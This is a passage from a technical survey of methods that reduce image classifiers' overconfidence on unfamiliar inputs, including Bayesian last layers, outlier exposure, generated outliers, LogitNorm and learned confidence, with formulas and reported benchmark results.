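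On ordinary unfamiliar photographs, the method changed confidence levels more than their ranking. When Kristiadi and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 network on images of house numbers, the method lowered average confidence from 62.5% to 45.9% but raised the AUROC only from 0.958 to 0.964. It added little computing time. Fitting the Gaussian took 23 seconds, and classifying the test set took 1.7 seconds instead of 1.2. The all-layer version took 151 seconds to classify the same set.

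### Making the confidence fall all the way

In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, the same three researchers addressed the remaining overconfidence by making the uncertainty grow faster than the score.

A network has finitely many ReLU units, and beyond some distance no more of them switch on. Suppose instead that there were infinitely many extra units, spaced evenly outwards from the data, with independent random weights that average zero. A unit that switches on at position $c$ contributes its weight times $x-c$ to the score once the input $x$ has passed $c$. Adding up the variances of all the units that are on gives

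$$\sigma^2\int_0^x (x-c)^2\,dc=\frac{\sigma^2x^3}{3},$$

where $\sigma^2$ now stands for a scale that the engineer chooses. The variance grows with the cube of the distance because a more distant input switches on more units, each of which also contributes more.

The engineer doesn't have to build these units, because the formula gives their combined effect. To classify an input, the engineer draws plausible weights from the Bayesian network, computes the class scores, adds random noise of the calculated variance to each score and applies the softmax. Averaging over many draws gives the final probabilities. The noise has a mean of zero and is negligible near the data, so predictions for familiar inputs barely change. Far from the data, the numerator in the two-class formula grows with the distance $\alpha$ and the denominator with $\alpha^{3/2}$, so the fraction shrinks to zero and the confidence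 falls to 50%. For $C$ classes, the researchers proved that the confidence approaches exactly $1/C$ in every direction, within the approximations they use to calculate the probabilities.

The earlier two-class example shows the difference. The mean score is half the distance from the origin. In the Bayesian column, the score's standard deviation equals its mean. The last column adds a variance of one hundredth of the distance cubed.

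| Distance | Single set of weights | Bayesian last layer | With cubic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73.1% | 70.0% | 69.8% |
| 10 | 99.3% | 82.1% | 78.6% |
| 100 | above 99.9% | 83.1% | 67.1% |
| 10,000 | above 99.9% | 83.1% | 52.0% |

The confidence in the last column first rises and then falls slowly, so we can infer little about moderately distant inputs from a guarantee about the limit. The researchers acknowledge that the basic version has little effect near the data, so they also calculate the same kind of variance from the activations of every hidden layer, in addition to the input. This version still leaves the trained weights unchanged.

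They compared the methods by FPR@95, averaged over five unfamiliar datasets for each training set.

| Training data | Ordinary network | Bayesian last layer | Extension, tuned on familiar data | Extension, also tuned on noise images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28.2% | 24.8% | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| SVHN | 17.8% | 15.7% | 13.8% | 9.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 38.9% | 29.8% | 29.6% | 24.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.2% | 69.5% | 65.8% | 63.0% |

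The extension removed most of the errors on MNIST, where the Bayesian last layer had helped little. On CIFAR-10 it added almost nothing until the researchers also used noise images to set the scale of the variance, and on CIFAR-100 the best version still accepted 63% of unfamiliar images. Tuning on noise also made confidence on familiar images match accuracy slightly less well. The researchers attribute this to using only one scale for each layer, which cannot give high variance to unfamiliar inputs and low variance to nearby training data.

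## The case for training on example outliers

Methods that change only the output layer often need some unfamiliar inputs to tune their settings. Other researchers use such inputs to train the whole network. In their view, a network is unsure only where training has made it so. The ordinary loss depends only on the training examples, so a digit classifier can give any answer to a picture of a horse without affecting the loss. If the training also includes outliers, the loss can penalise confident answers to them. The architecture stays the same, and predictions take no longer.

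### A penalty for confidence on outliers

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, proposed a "confidence loss" with two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p(x))\big].$$

The part before the plus sign is the usual loss, averaged over familiar examples, where $y$ is the correct class. The other part is an average over outliers, and $\beta$ sets its weight. $U$ is the uniform prediction, which gives each of the $K$ classes a probability of $1/K$, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the network's prediction is from it:

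$$\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{1/K}{p_k}.$$

The penalty is zero for a uniform prediction. For the horse that a digit classifier called a 7 with 97.8% confidence, it is 3.12.

A short calculation shows what this loss can achieve. Suppose the network were flexible enough to choose its probabilities separately for every input. Write $q_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $q_{\text{out}}(x)$ for how common the input $x$ is among the familiar data and among the outliers, and $t_k(x)$ for the true probability of class $k$. The loss is then smallest when

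$$p_k(x)=\frac{q_{\text{in}}(x)\,t_k(x)+\beta\,q_{\text{out}}(x)/K}{q_{\text{in}}(x)+\beta\,q_{\text{out}}(x)}.$$

The network gives the true class probabilities where only familiar data occur and $1/K$ for every class where only outliers occur. If a clear picture of a 7 were equally common in both sets, with $\beta=1$ and ten classes, the optimal probability for the 7 would be only 55%, so outliers that overlap with the familiar data do harm. For an input that occurs in neither set, numerator and denominator are both zero, and any output is optimal under the loss. Most inputs that a classifier receives in use are new to it, so the method depends on how well training on the outliers generalizes to them.

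Lee and colleagues illustrated this with two classes of points in the plane and 100 outliers. With the outliers scattered over a square from −50 to 50 along each axis, the network was still overconfident close to the classes. With the outliers drawn from a smaller square, from −20 to 20, and so about six times as dense, the network was confident only on the classes themselves within the large square. Lee and colleagues expect that enough outliers from the large square would work equally well, but the number needed to cover the space of all possible images would be almost infinite. They concluded that outliers near the data are more effective for training than distant ones. Their plots end at the edge of the large square, but if the network used ReLUs, as in their other toy example, Hein and colleagues' theorem implies that it becomes fully confident again somewhere beyond that edge.

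### A generator of boundary examples

To obtain nearby outliers for images, Lee and colleagues trained a second network to produce them. They started from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator $G$ turns random numbers into images and a discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that an image is real. An ordinary GAN trains the generator to fool the discriminator. Lee and colleagues added the confidence penalty to its objective:

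$$\min_G\max_D\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{G}\big[\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p(x))\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[\log D(x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{G}\big[\log(1-D(x))\big].$$

The added term rewards images on which the classifier has low confidence, which pushes the generator away from typical training images, while the GAN terms keep it from moving too far from them. On two clusters of points, an ordinary GAN generated points in the dense centres, while the modified one generated them around the edges. The full method alternates between updating the GAN and training the classifier to have low confidence on the generated images.

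They compared this with using a single real dataset as outliers. The table gives FPR@95 for a CIFAR-10 classifier, converted from the rejection rates they report.

| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary training | House numbers as outliers | Generated outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 86.3% | 0.2% | 74.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 86.4% | 90.1% | 65.0% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 86.0% | 89.5% | 60.9% |

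Training on house numbers as outliers fixed the classifier's overconfidence on house numbers but slightly worsened it on other pictures. When the roles were reversed, a house-number classifier trained with CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers accepted almost none of the LSUN scenes, compared with 53.7% before. Photographs of animals and vehicles vary far more than house numbers do, which probably explains the difference. The generated outliers helped on all three datasets, although the classifier still accepted most of the unfamiliar images. These results somewhat overstate how well the training works, because Lee and colleagues tuned the training settings separately for each unfamiliar dataset, using 1,000 of its images.

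Lee and colleagues also tried giving outliers a class of their own instead of training the classifier to make uniform predictions on them. With house numbers as the outliers, the CIFAR-10 classifier recognised house numbers almost perfectly but accepted every LSUN scene at the 95% threshold. They attribute the failure on LSUN to overfitting to the outliers used in training.

### Noise images and the most confident image nearby

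Hein and colleagues used noise as outliers to avoid collecting images or needing a generator. They made half of the noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images and the other half by choosing every pixel value at random. They then blurred the noise to give it larger patches of light and dark, more like those in photographs. Because blurring reduces contrast, they stretched the pixel values back to the full range.

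In confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), half of every training batch consists of such images, and the penalty for each is the logarithm of the classifier's confidence. Like Lee and colleagues' penalty, it is smallest when all classes are equally probable. Hein and colleagues expected CEDA to leave confident errors close to the noise images it trains on, since there are too many possible noise images to cover. Adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET) therefore searches the surroundings of each noise image $Z$ for the most confident answer:

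$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}L_{\text{CE}}(y_i,f(x_i))+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert u-Z\rVert_\infty\le 0.3}\;\max_{l}\,\log p_l(u)\Big].$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual loss. The outer maximum allows each pixel to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). An optimiser searches for the worst image $u$ in 40 steps of 0.0075 each, just enough to reach that limit. Each step changes the image in a direction that raises the classifier's confidence. Training then updates the weights to lower the confidence on that image. Lee and colleagues' generator tends to produce images the classifier is already unsure about, so it does not search for confident errors.

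Each step of the search needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so by a rough count an ACET batch takes about 20 times as much computation as a CEDA batch of the same size. Hein and colleagues describe the amount of computation as similar to that of standard adversarial training, which runs the same kind of search around real images.

They tested the networks with a stronger search of 200 steps. For CIFAR-10, the average confidence on the resulting adversarial noise was 100.0% after ordinary training, 98.5% after CEDA and 11.2% after ACET, where 10% is ideal. On noise without any search, CEDA and ACET both gave 10.0%. The CEDA network had therefore learned to recognise the noise it trained on but not the inputs around it. MNIST was an exception, with an average confidence on adversarial noise of 10.2% for CEDA and 16.2% for ACET.

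Neither method cost much accuracy on the familiar test images.

| Training data | Test error, ordinary | Test error, CEDA | Test error, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.51% | 0.74% | 0.66% |
| SVHN | 3.53% | 3.50% | 3.52% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.87% | 8.87% | 8.44% |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.97% | 32.74% | 32.24% |

ACET also lowered confidence on some inputs that were not used in training. When Hein and colleagues altered real CIFAR-10 test images to make the classifier confidently wrong, its average confidence was 63.3% after ACET and 100.0% after ordinary training. The gains were uneven on other image datasets.

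### What training leaves far away

The trained networks still use ReLUs, so the theorem applies to them. Hein and colleagues repeated their scaling test on networks trained with ACET. The test scales up noise images until the network is 99.9% confident. In the table, "still confident" means the network is more than 95% confident after the scaled images are returned to the valid range.

| Training data | Median factor, ordinary | Median factor, ACET | Still confident in valid range, ordinary | Still confident in valid range, ACET |
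|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 49.8 | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

After training on example outliers, the noise had to grow more than five times as much as before to produce the effect on CIFAR-10, but the factor did not change on CIFAR-100. The training did not remove the effect on either dataset.

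The last two columns are more favourable. On CIFAR-100, none of the images received high confidence once their pixel values were back in the valid range, even with the same scaling factor. A likely reason is that ACET trains only on images with roughly valid pixel values, so it has little control over the network's outputs outside that range. The result inside the range matters more for a camera, which can't produce pixel values outside it. On SVHN, however, half of the images still received high confidence even inside the range.

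### Real images as outliers

Outlier exposure uses large collections of real data. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) briefly fine-tuned a trained classifier with a penalty that differs from Lee and colleagues' only by a constant. For small images, they took outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of web pictures. For larger images they used ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 classes, and for text, sentences from Wikipedia. They kept the outliers separate from the unfamiliar test data and did not tune the settings for each test dataset.

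The table shows AUROC, averaged over many unfamiliar datasets, with the classifier's confidence as the score.

| Training data | Before | After outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.893 | 0.978 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.731 | 0.879 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.649 | 0.922 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.665 | 0.906 |
| 20 Newsgroups (discussion posts) | 0.827 | 0.977 |
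| TREC (questions) | 0.821 | 0.993 |
| SST (film reviews) | 0.616 | 0.893 |

They also report the false alarm rate, which is the share of familiar inputs that the classifier flags when its threshold catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. For CIFAR-10, this rate fell from 34.9% to 9.5%. The FPR@95 used elsewhere in this field reverses the roles of familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

These gains on new datasets are the best evidence that what a classifier learns from outliers also applies to other unfamiliar inputs. The house-number classifier's training outliers were photographs of natural scenes and objects, yet it became better at flagging emojis and letters from street signs. The outliers therefore don't have to resemble the unfamiliar inputs that come later, at least when the familiar data are as uniform as house numbers.

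The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. A CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved when its outliers came from CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images but only ten classes. Yet 50,000 images from the much more varied web collection worked almost as well as the full collection. Hendrycks and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes as outliers. The area under the precision-recall curve, for which higher is better, rose from 78.5% with ten classes to 85.1% with 30, and barely rose further with more.

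Artificial outliers did worse in Hendrycks and colleagues' tests. When they added noise to familiar images to make outliers, the classifier memorised the noise pattern and detected no new outliers. Hein and colleagues' noise retains no recognisable picture, and ACET keeps changing it, which may make it harder to memorise. Hendrycks and colleagues also retested Lee and colleagues' generator without tuning it to each test dataset. The generator raised a CIFAR-10 classifier's AUROC only from 0.881 to 0.896, and further training on real outliers raised the AUROC to 0.972.

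The two groups agree less about whether outliers should be close to the familiar data. Hendrycks and colleagues found that text outliers worked better after being made more similar to the training text, because otherwise the network could distinguish the two by some superficial cue. But when they gave more weight to the most difficult image outliers, the classifier became slightly worse at detecting noise. Training on nearby outliers therefore does not automatically help a network detect distant inputs, although it did in the plane.

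### When the outliers don't match what comes later

The main objection to outlier exposure is that nobody knows in advance what the unfamiliar inputs will be. *Out-of-distribution Detection with Implicit Outlier Transformation* (2023) warns that later inputs can differ from the outliers used in training, and that the network may still be overconfident about those that do. Lee and colleagues' experiment with house numbers is a clear example.

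Several methods are meant to narrow the gap by making better use of a limited collection of outliers. *Implicit Outlier Transformation* alters the outliers, *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation* (2023) extrapolates from them to more varied ones, and *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) augments their distribution. This should help if the real unfamiliar inputs lie near the collection or just beyond it, but is less likely to help with inputs of an entirely different kind.

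In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise the more basic objection that outlier exposure, like other remedies, fails to address the mismatch between what a classifier learns and what detection requires. A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs learns only features that separate the two, so it may confidently label an aeroplane a cat or a dog. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The features of cats and dogs overlapped so much that a detector based on distances between features had an AUROC of 0.537, close to chance.

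In the same example, if the outliers include dogs, the penalty trains the network to distinguish dogs from cats, which ordinary training does not. The large gains that Hendrycks and colleagues measured on unseen datasets suggest that networks do learn useful features in this way. But if the outliers were only pictures of textures, the network would not be trained to recognize this difference and could go on treating dogs as cats. Li and colleagues' objection therefore applies fully to classifiers that never see outliers, and applies less as the outliers become more varied.

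### Outliers made in feature space

A large collection of outliers also needs cleaning. A web collection may contain horses, which are familiar to a CIFAR-10 classifier, and training on them as outliers would lower its confidence on horses. *VOS* (2022), short for "virtual outlier synthesis", avoids collecting and cleaning outliers by making them from the familiar data.

VOS generates outliers as feature vectors instead of images. For each class, it fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of the training examples, draws new vectors from that distribution and keeps the least likely ones, which lie at the edge of the class. The classifier then learns to separate these artificial features from real ones by their energy score. Drawing vectors takes much less computation than generating images, and the method also works for object detectors, which find and label several objects in one image.

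The weakness is that artificial features skip the hidden layers, so they can directly train only the later part of the network to be unsure in the right places. If the hidden layers give dogs the same features as cats, no outlier in feature space can separate the two. In a later comparison on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in a hundred classes, VOS had an average FPR@95 of 49.0%, no better than the 48.7% of an ordinary network with the energy score.

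### Outliers from image generators

Recent methods generate whole pictures instead, so that the outliers train every layer. Most use diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image appears. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) describes Dream-OOD, an early method of this kind. There is no obvious text prompt to give a diffusion model for something just outside the class of hens. Dream-OOD therefore represents the familiar images in the same space as the model's text prompts, picks new points in that space and uses the model to turn them into realistic pictures.

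Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) say in *GOOD* that a small change in that space can have an unpredictable effect on the picture, which may look just like a familiar image or have nothing to do with the class. They use the classifier itself to steer the generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, which needs no further training. Generation starts with a prompt that names a familiar class. At each step, the method calculates how to change the image to raise either the energy or the distance from the image's feature to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the training features.

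Steps that are too small produce images of ordinary hens, while steps that are too large produce images so strange that the classifier learns little from them. Gao and colleagues therefore mix images from 25 combinations of step sizes. Many still look roughly like hens but have a distorted comb, feathers or claws. They generated 23,000 images and used them to continue training a classifier on ImageNet-100, with the same kind of energy loss as VOS. They tested the classifier on images of plants and animals, two sets of scenes, and textures.

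| Method | Source of outliers | FPR@95 | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score, ordinary network | None | 48.7% | 0.895 | 87.6% |
| VOS | Features | 49.0% | 0.900 | 87.5% |
| Dream-OOD | Diffusion model | 38.8% | 0.920 | 87.5% |
| NCIS (2024) | Diffusion model | 33.9% | 0.933 | 87.2% |
| GOOD, energy score | Diffusion model | 30.8% | 0.928 | 87.2% |
| GOOD, combined score | Diffusion model | 17.7% | 0.963 | 87.2% |

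The last two rows separate the effect of the outliers from that of a new warning score. With the ordinary energy score, GOOD's training reduced FPR@95 from 48.7% to 30.8%, a large gain over the ordinary network but a small one over NCIS, which has a slightly higher AUROC. The further drop to 17.7% comes from a score that combines energy with distance in feature space. The method sets the balance between the two by comparing the test inputs as a group with familiar validation images. A classifier that receives one image at a time could not calculate that balance, so the 17.7% is not directly comparable with the other results.

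Training on generated outliers also worked less well for some kinds of images. The full method accepted 19.5% of texture images, whereas a nearest-neighbour score on a network trained without outliers accepted 12.9%. Gao and colleagues say this is because Stable Diffusion has difficulty producing texture-like features. On CIFAR-100, a version with a smaller diffusion model reduced the average FPR@95 from 48.3% to 19.5% but still accepted 54.9% of the pictures of scenes.

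These results measure only separation; Gao and colleagues do not report average confidence. Their loss acts on the energy, which can rise without changing the softmax probabilities, whereas the penalties used by Lee, Hein and Hendrycks act directly on the probabilities.

Other recent work concerns which outliers to generate. Sun and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Empirical Support*, argue that it isn't enough for an outlier to lie where training data are sparse. It may have drifted into another class, or the generator may be unable to turn it into a meaningful picture. Their method gives every point $z$ in feature space an energy of its own, different from the classifier's:

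$$E(z)=-\varepsilon\log\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{-d(z,z_i)/\varepsilon}\right),$$

where $z_1,\dots,z_n$ are the features of the training examples, $d$ is a measure of distance and $\varepsilon$ controls how quickly the influence of an example fades. The energy is high where few examples are near. The method starts from the training examples with the highest energy and adds small random changes. It keeps only candidates that have enough energy and still point in roughly the same direction as their class, and turns the one with the highest energy into an image. With squared Euclidean distance, the energy ranks points exactly as a standard density estimate would, so in that case the check on the class is the main difference from a search for sparse regions. Sun and Liu report that the resulting outliers improve robustness on both images and time series.

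Outliers that closely resemble a familiar class can be a disadvantage when the unfamiliar inputs are very different. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) prompted language models that accept images to suggest outliers. When given familiar pictures, the models suggested very similar things, which worked for near OOD inputs but not for far ones. For far inputs, the method starts with text alone, generates pictures from the suggestions and then prompts the model to elaborate on them.

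*Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) uses Stable Diffusion to replace some familiar objects in street photographs with artificial outliers, and trains an object detector to find these as an extra class. The paper reports that this class transfers to real unfamiliar objects. Lee and colleagues' extra class did not transfer, but its only examples were house numbers.

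## The case for changing the training loss without outliers

Researchers who train a classifier with outliers, whether collected or generated, have to guess what inputs it will receive later. Some researchers think this guess is unnecessary. They attribute much of the overconfidence to cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which pushes class scores far beyond what correct classification needs. A different loss could prevent this using only familiar data.

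### Why cross-entropy keeps raising the scores

Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. Suppose a two-class network gives a training example a score of 1 for the correct class and −1 for the other. The prediction is already right, but training can still lower the loss by multiplying both scores by the same factor. The last column below shows how this scaling affects an unfamiliar input with initial scores of 0.5 and −0.5.

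| Factor | Loss on the training example | Confidence on the training example | Confidence on the unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.127 | 88.1% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 0.018 | 98.2% | 88.1% |
| 4 | 0.0003 | 99.97% | 98.2% |

The loss never reaches zero, so larger scores always lower it a little more on correctly classified examples. They raise it on misclassified ones, but a large network often ends up misclassifying hardly any of its training examples. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, proved that enlarging the scores in this way never lowers the confidence or changes the predicted class, whatever the number of classes. They also measured the length of the score vector, $\lVert f\rVert=\sqrt{f_1^2+\dots+f_K^2}$, while a CIFAR-10 network was training, and found that it kept growing for both familiar pictures and house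 numbers.

This explains high confidence better than it explains poor separation. Multiplying all scores by one factor is temperature scaling in reverse, and in the two-class example it leaves the ranking of the inputs unchanged. To improve detection, a new loss has to change how familiar inputs score relative to unfamiliar ones.

### Logit normalisation

Wei and colleagues' remedy, logit normalisation or LogitNorm, divides the scores by their length before computing the loss:

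$$L=-\log\frac{e^{f_y/(\tau\lVert f\rVert)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{f_k/(\tau\lVert f\rVert)}}.$$

Here $y$ is the correct class and $\tau$ is a temperature that the engineer chooses. Every score vector now enters the loss with the same length, $1/\tau$. Scores of 1 and −1 give the same loss as scores of 4 and −4, so training can lower the loss only by changing the direction of the vector.

The temperature limits how confident the network can be during training. With ten classes and a logit vector of length $1/\tau$, the correct class's logit can exceed all the others by at most $1.054/\tau$. At $\tau=1$, this limits the correct class's probability to 24%, so even a perfectly classified example has a loss of 1.42. Wei and colleagues proved a looser lower bound on the loss, $\log(1+(K-1)e^{-2/\tau})$, and warn that a high minimum makes training difficult. They used $\tau=0.04$ for CIFAR-10, which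 allows a logit difference of 26 and a loss close to zero.

They make predictions by applying the ordinary softmax to the original scores, without dividing by the length. So the length still affects the confidence, and after LogitNorm training it differs greatly between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The table compares three losses on CIFAR-10, including cross-entropy with an added penalty on the length. The last two columns are averages over six unfamiliar datasets.

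| Training loss | Length, familiar pictures | Length, house numbers | FPR@95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 12.80 | 10.91 | 49.5% | 0.916 |
| Cross-entropy with length penalty | 1.90 | 1.74 | 57.6% | 0.733 |
| LogitNorm | 1.48 | 0.49 | 15.7% | 0.969 |

The penalty shortened the vectors for familiar pictures and for house numbers by about the same proportion, and detection got worse. After LogitNorm, the vectors for familiar pictures were three times as long as those for house numbers. The loss ignores length and uses only familiar data, so nothing in it requires this difference, and the evidence for the difference is experimental.

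The unfamiliar datasets were house numbers, textures and four sets of scenes. Wei and colleagues trained each network five times. The method does use artificial outliers, but only to choose $\tau$, which they set using random noise images. For the CIFAR-10 network, FPR@95 on house numbers fell from 50.3% to 8.0%. For the CIFAR-100 network, the average FPR@95 across the six datasets fell from 79.8% to 58.5%, although on Places365, one of the sets of scenes, FPR@95 fell only from 81.1% to 80.2%. Accuracy hardly changed on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100.

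Switching from softmax confidence to the energy score gives part of the gain without retraining. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the switch lowered the average FPR@95 from 49.5% to 26.8%.

LogitNorm also makes the network's confidence on familiar inputs far too low. With ten classes, a score vector of length 1.48 can't give a confidence above 35%, although the network is right about 95% of the time. The expected calibration error, the average difference between confidence and accuracy, was 67.0%, against 3.2% for cross-entropy. Temperature scaling reduced it to 0.4%, slightly better than the 0.7% that cross-entropy reached with the same correction. But the correction also raises confidence on unfamiliar inputs. A temperature of 0.1, for example, lengthens a score vector from 0.49 to 4.9, which allows a confidence of up to 95%. LogitNorm networks' very low confidence on unfamiliar inputs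 is therefore partly due to their short score vectors. The classifier is also still a ReLU network with a softmax, so Hein and colleagues' theorem applies to it far from the data.

### Later tests and a successor

Wei and colleagues' six datasets did not include inputs chosen to resemble the training classes. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2025) retests the method on such inputs (near OOD) and on less similar ones (far OOD), and compares it with their own extension of it, ELogitNorm. The table gives AUROC with softmax confidence as the score. ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K are sets of photographs in 200 and 1,000 classes.

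| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | Cross-entropy | LogitNorm | ELogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.880 | 0.923 | 0.929 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.907 | 0.967 | 0.967 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 0.803 | 0.785 | 0.797 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 0.778 | 0.815 | 0.845 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 0.833 | 0.827 | 0.831 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 0.901 | 0.930 | 0.936 |
| ImageNet-1K | Near | 0.760 | 0.746 | 0.769 |
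| ImageNet-1K | Far | 0.852 | 0.915 | 0.932 |

When Ding and colleagues retested LogitNorm, it beat cross-entropy on far inputs on all four datasets but did worse on near inputs on every dataset except CIFAR-10. It also reduced accuracy more than Wei and colleagues had found. After 200 passes through the CIFAR-100 data, accuracy was 76.1% with LogitNorm and 77.5% with cross-entropy. Ding and colleagues had a rival method to promote, but their retest confirms the original result on CIFAR-10.

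Ding and colleagues trace the weaknesses to the features. After LogitNorm training, the features varied along only a few directions, so the network had lost information that could help distinguish similar images. They argue that the length of the score vector is roughly proportional to the feature's distance from the origin, and that dividing by this distance makes the features collapse towards the origin. The measurement is more convincing than the explanation, because LogitNorm's loss barely changes when a feature moves straight towards the origin.

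ELogitNorm divides the scores by the feature's average distance from the decision boundaries instead:

$$D(z)=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i\neq m}\frac{\lvert (w_m-w_i)^\top z+(b_m-b_i)\rvert}{\lVert w_m-w_i\rVert}.$$

Here $z$ is the feature, $m$ is the predicted class, and $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the output layer's weights and constant for class $i$. Each term is the distance from $z$ to the boundary where classes $m$ and $i$ have equal scores. The method has no $\tau$ to choose, so it doesn't need noise images either.

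ELogitNorm kept accuracy close to that of cross-entropy and did better than LogitNorm on near inputs, but on CIFAR-100 it still lowered the near-OOD AUROC for all six warning scores that Ding and colleagues tried. On ImageNet-1K, it had a small average gain, but AUROC fell from 0.721 to 0.705 on the harder of the two near datasets.

Other replacements for cross-entropy don't reliably help either. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (2026) compared cross-entropy with three other losses. One trains a network to arrange features by similarity, another to place them near class prototypes and the third to rank examples correctly. Cross-entropy gave the most consistent balance of accuracy and detection. However, each loss had its own warning score, so the differences don't come from the losses alone. The comparison also did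 not include LogitNorm.

### A learned confidence output

DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, kept the softmax for choosing the class and trained a separate output to estimate confidence. A small branch receives the same feature as the output layer and computes a number $c$ between 0 and 1. They compare the training to an exam in which students can ask for hints but lose some marks for each one. The value of $c$ determines how much of the correct answer goes into the prediction:

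$$p'_k=c\,p_k+(1-c)\,y_k,\qquad L=-\log p'_y-\lambda\log c,$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\lambda$ is the price of a hint. With $c=1$ there is no hint and no penalty. As $c$ approaches 0, the prediction approaches the correct answer and the penalty grows without limit.

For a given probability $p_y$ of the correct class, setting the derivative with respect to $c$ to zero gives the value with the lowest loss:

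$$c=\frac{\lambda}{(1+\lambda)(1-p_y)},$$

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With $\lambda=0.1$, a probability of 50% leads to $c=0.18$, and any probability above 91% leads to $c=1$. The branch computes $c$ without access to the label, so it can lower the loss only by learning which features tend to go with mistakes.

The method can fail when training brings $p_y$ close to 1 for every example, because $c$ then becomes 1 everywhere and carries no information. DeVries and Taylor saw this happen and introduced a budget $\beta$ for the average penalty, $-\log c$. If the average penalty is below $\beta$, training lowers $\lambda$ so that hints add less to the loss, and if it is above $\beta$, training raises $\lambda$.

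They had to prevent two other failures. The network sometimes relied on hints instead of learning complicated class boundaries, so they gave hints for only half of each batch. On small datasets, the network could also memorise every example, which left no mistakes for the branch to learn from, so they kept some examples difficult by cropping and flipping the images and masking random patches.

DeVries and Taylor tested three architectures on a mixture of five sets of unfamiliar photographs. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, FPR@95 was 36.1% to 41.6% with softmax confidence and 19.2% to 28.9% with learned confidence. For networks trained on house numbers, learned confidence lowered the range from 12.2–15.7% to 4.2–5.3%. It increased the CIFAR-10 networks' classification error by about 0.2 percentage points. Learned confidence also beat ODIN in five of six comparisons after DeVries and Taylor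 added a small change to the input, similar to ODIN's. In the sixth, their method had an FPR@95 of 16.2% and ODIN had 7.8%. They tuned the size of the change on images from the unfamiliar test datasets, so this comparison did use unfamiliar inputs.

The branch learns to predict mistakes on familiar inputs, which is related to recognising unfamiliar ones but not the same. When DeVries and Taylor chose the detection threshold using misclassified familiar pictures, it usually worked only slightly worse than one chosen using unfamiliar pictures. But if the hidden layers map a dog and a cat to the same feature, as in Li and colleagues' example, the branch must give both the same $c$. The branch also computes $c$ with a sigmoid, so in a ReLU network $c$ can tend to 1 far from the data, as one-versus-rest outputs can.

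*BootOOD* (2025) also separates detection from classification. It generates training signals for unfamiliar inputs from familiar data and adds an output based on vector length, because learning to reject inputs that closely resemble familiar ones can otherwise put a heavy burden on the main classifier.

### Label smoothing and mixup

Two common training techniques that engineers often use to improve accuracy also discourage extreme scores. Label smoothing replaces the target of 100% for the correct class with a weighted average of that target and the uniform prediction. With ten classes and a weight of $\alpha=0.1$ on the uniform prediction, the targets are 91% for the correct class and 1% for each of the others. The loss is then lowest when the correct class's score exceeds each of the others by $\log 91\approx4.5$, so a larger lead no longer reduces it.

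By the argument against cross-entropy, this should help. Yet *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found that label smoothing made detection worse at every $\alpha$ tested, and more so at larger values, even though it improved accuracy and calibration. Writing out the smoothed loss helps to explain why. Apart from a constant, it equals

$$(1-\alpha)\big(-\log p_y\big)+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p).$$

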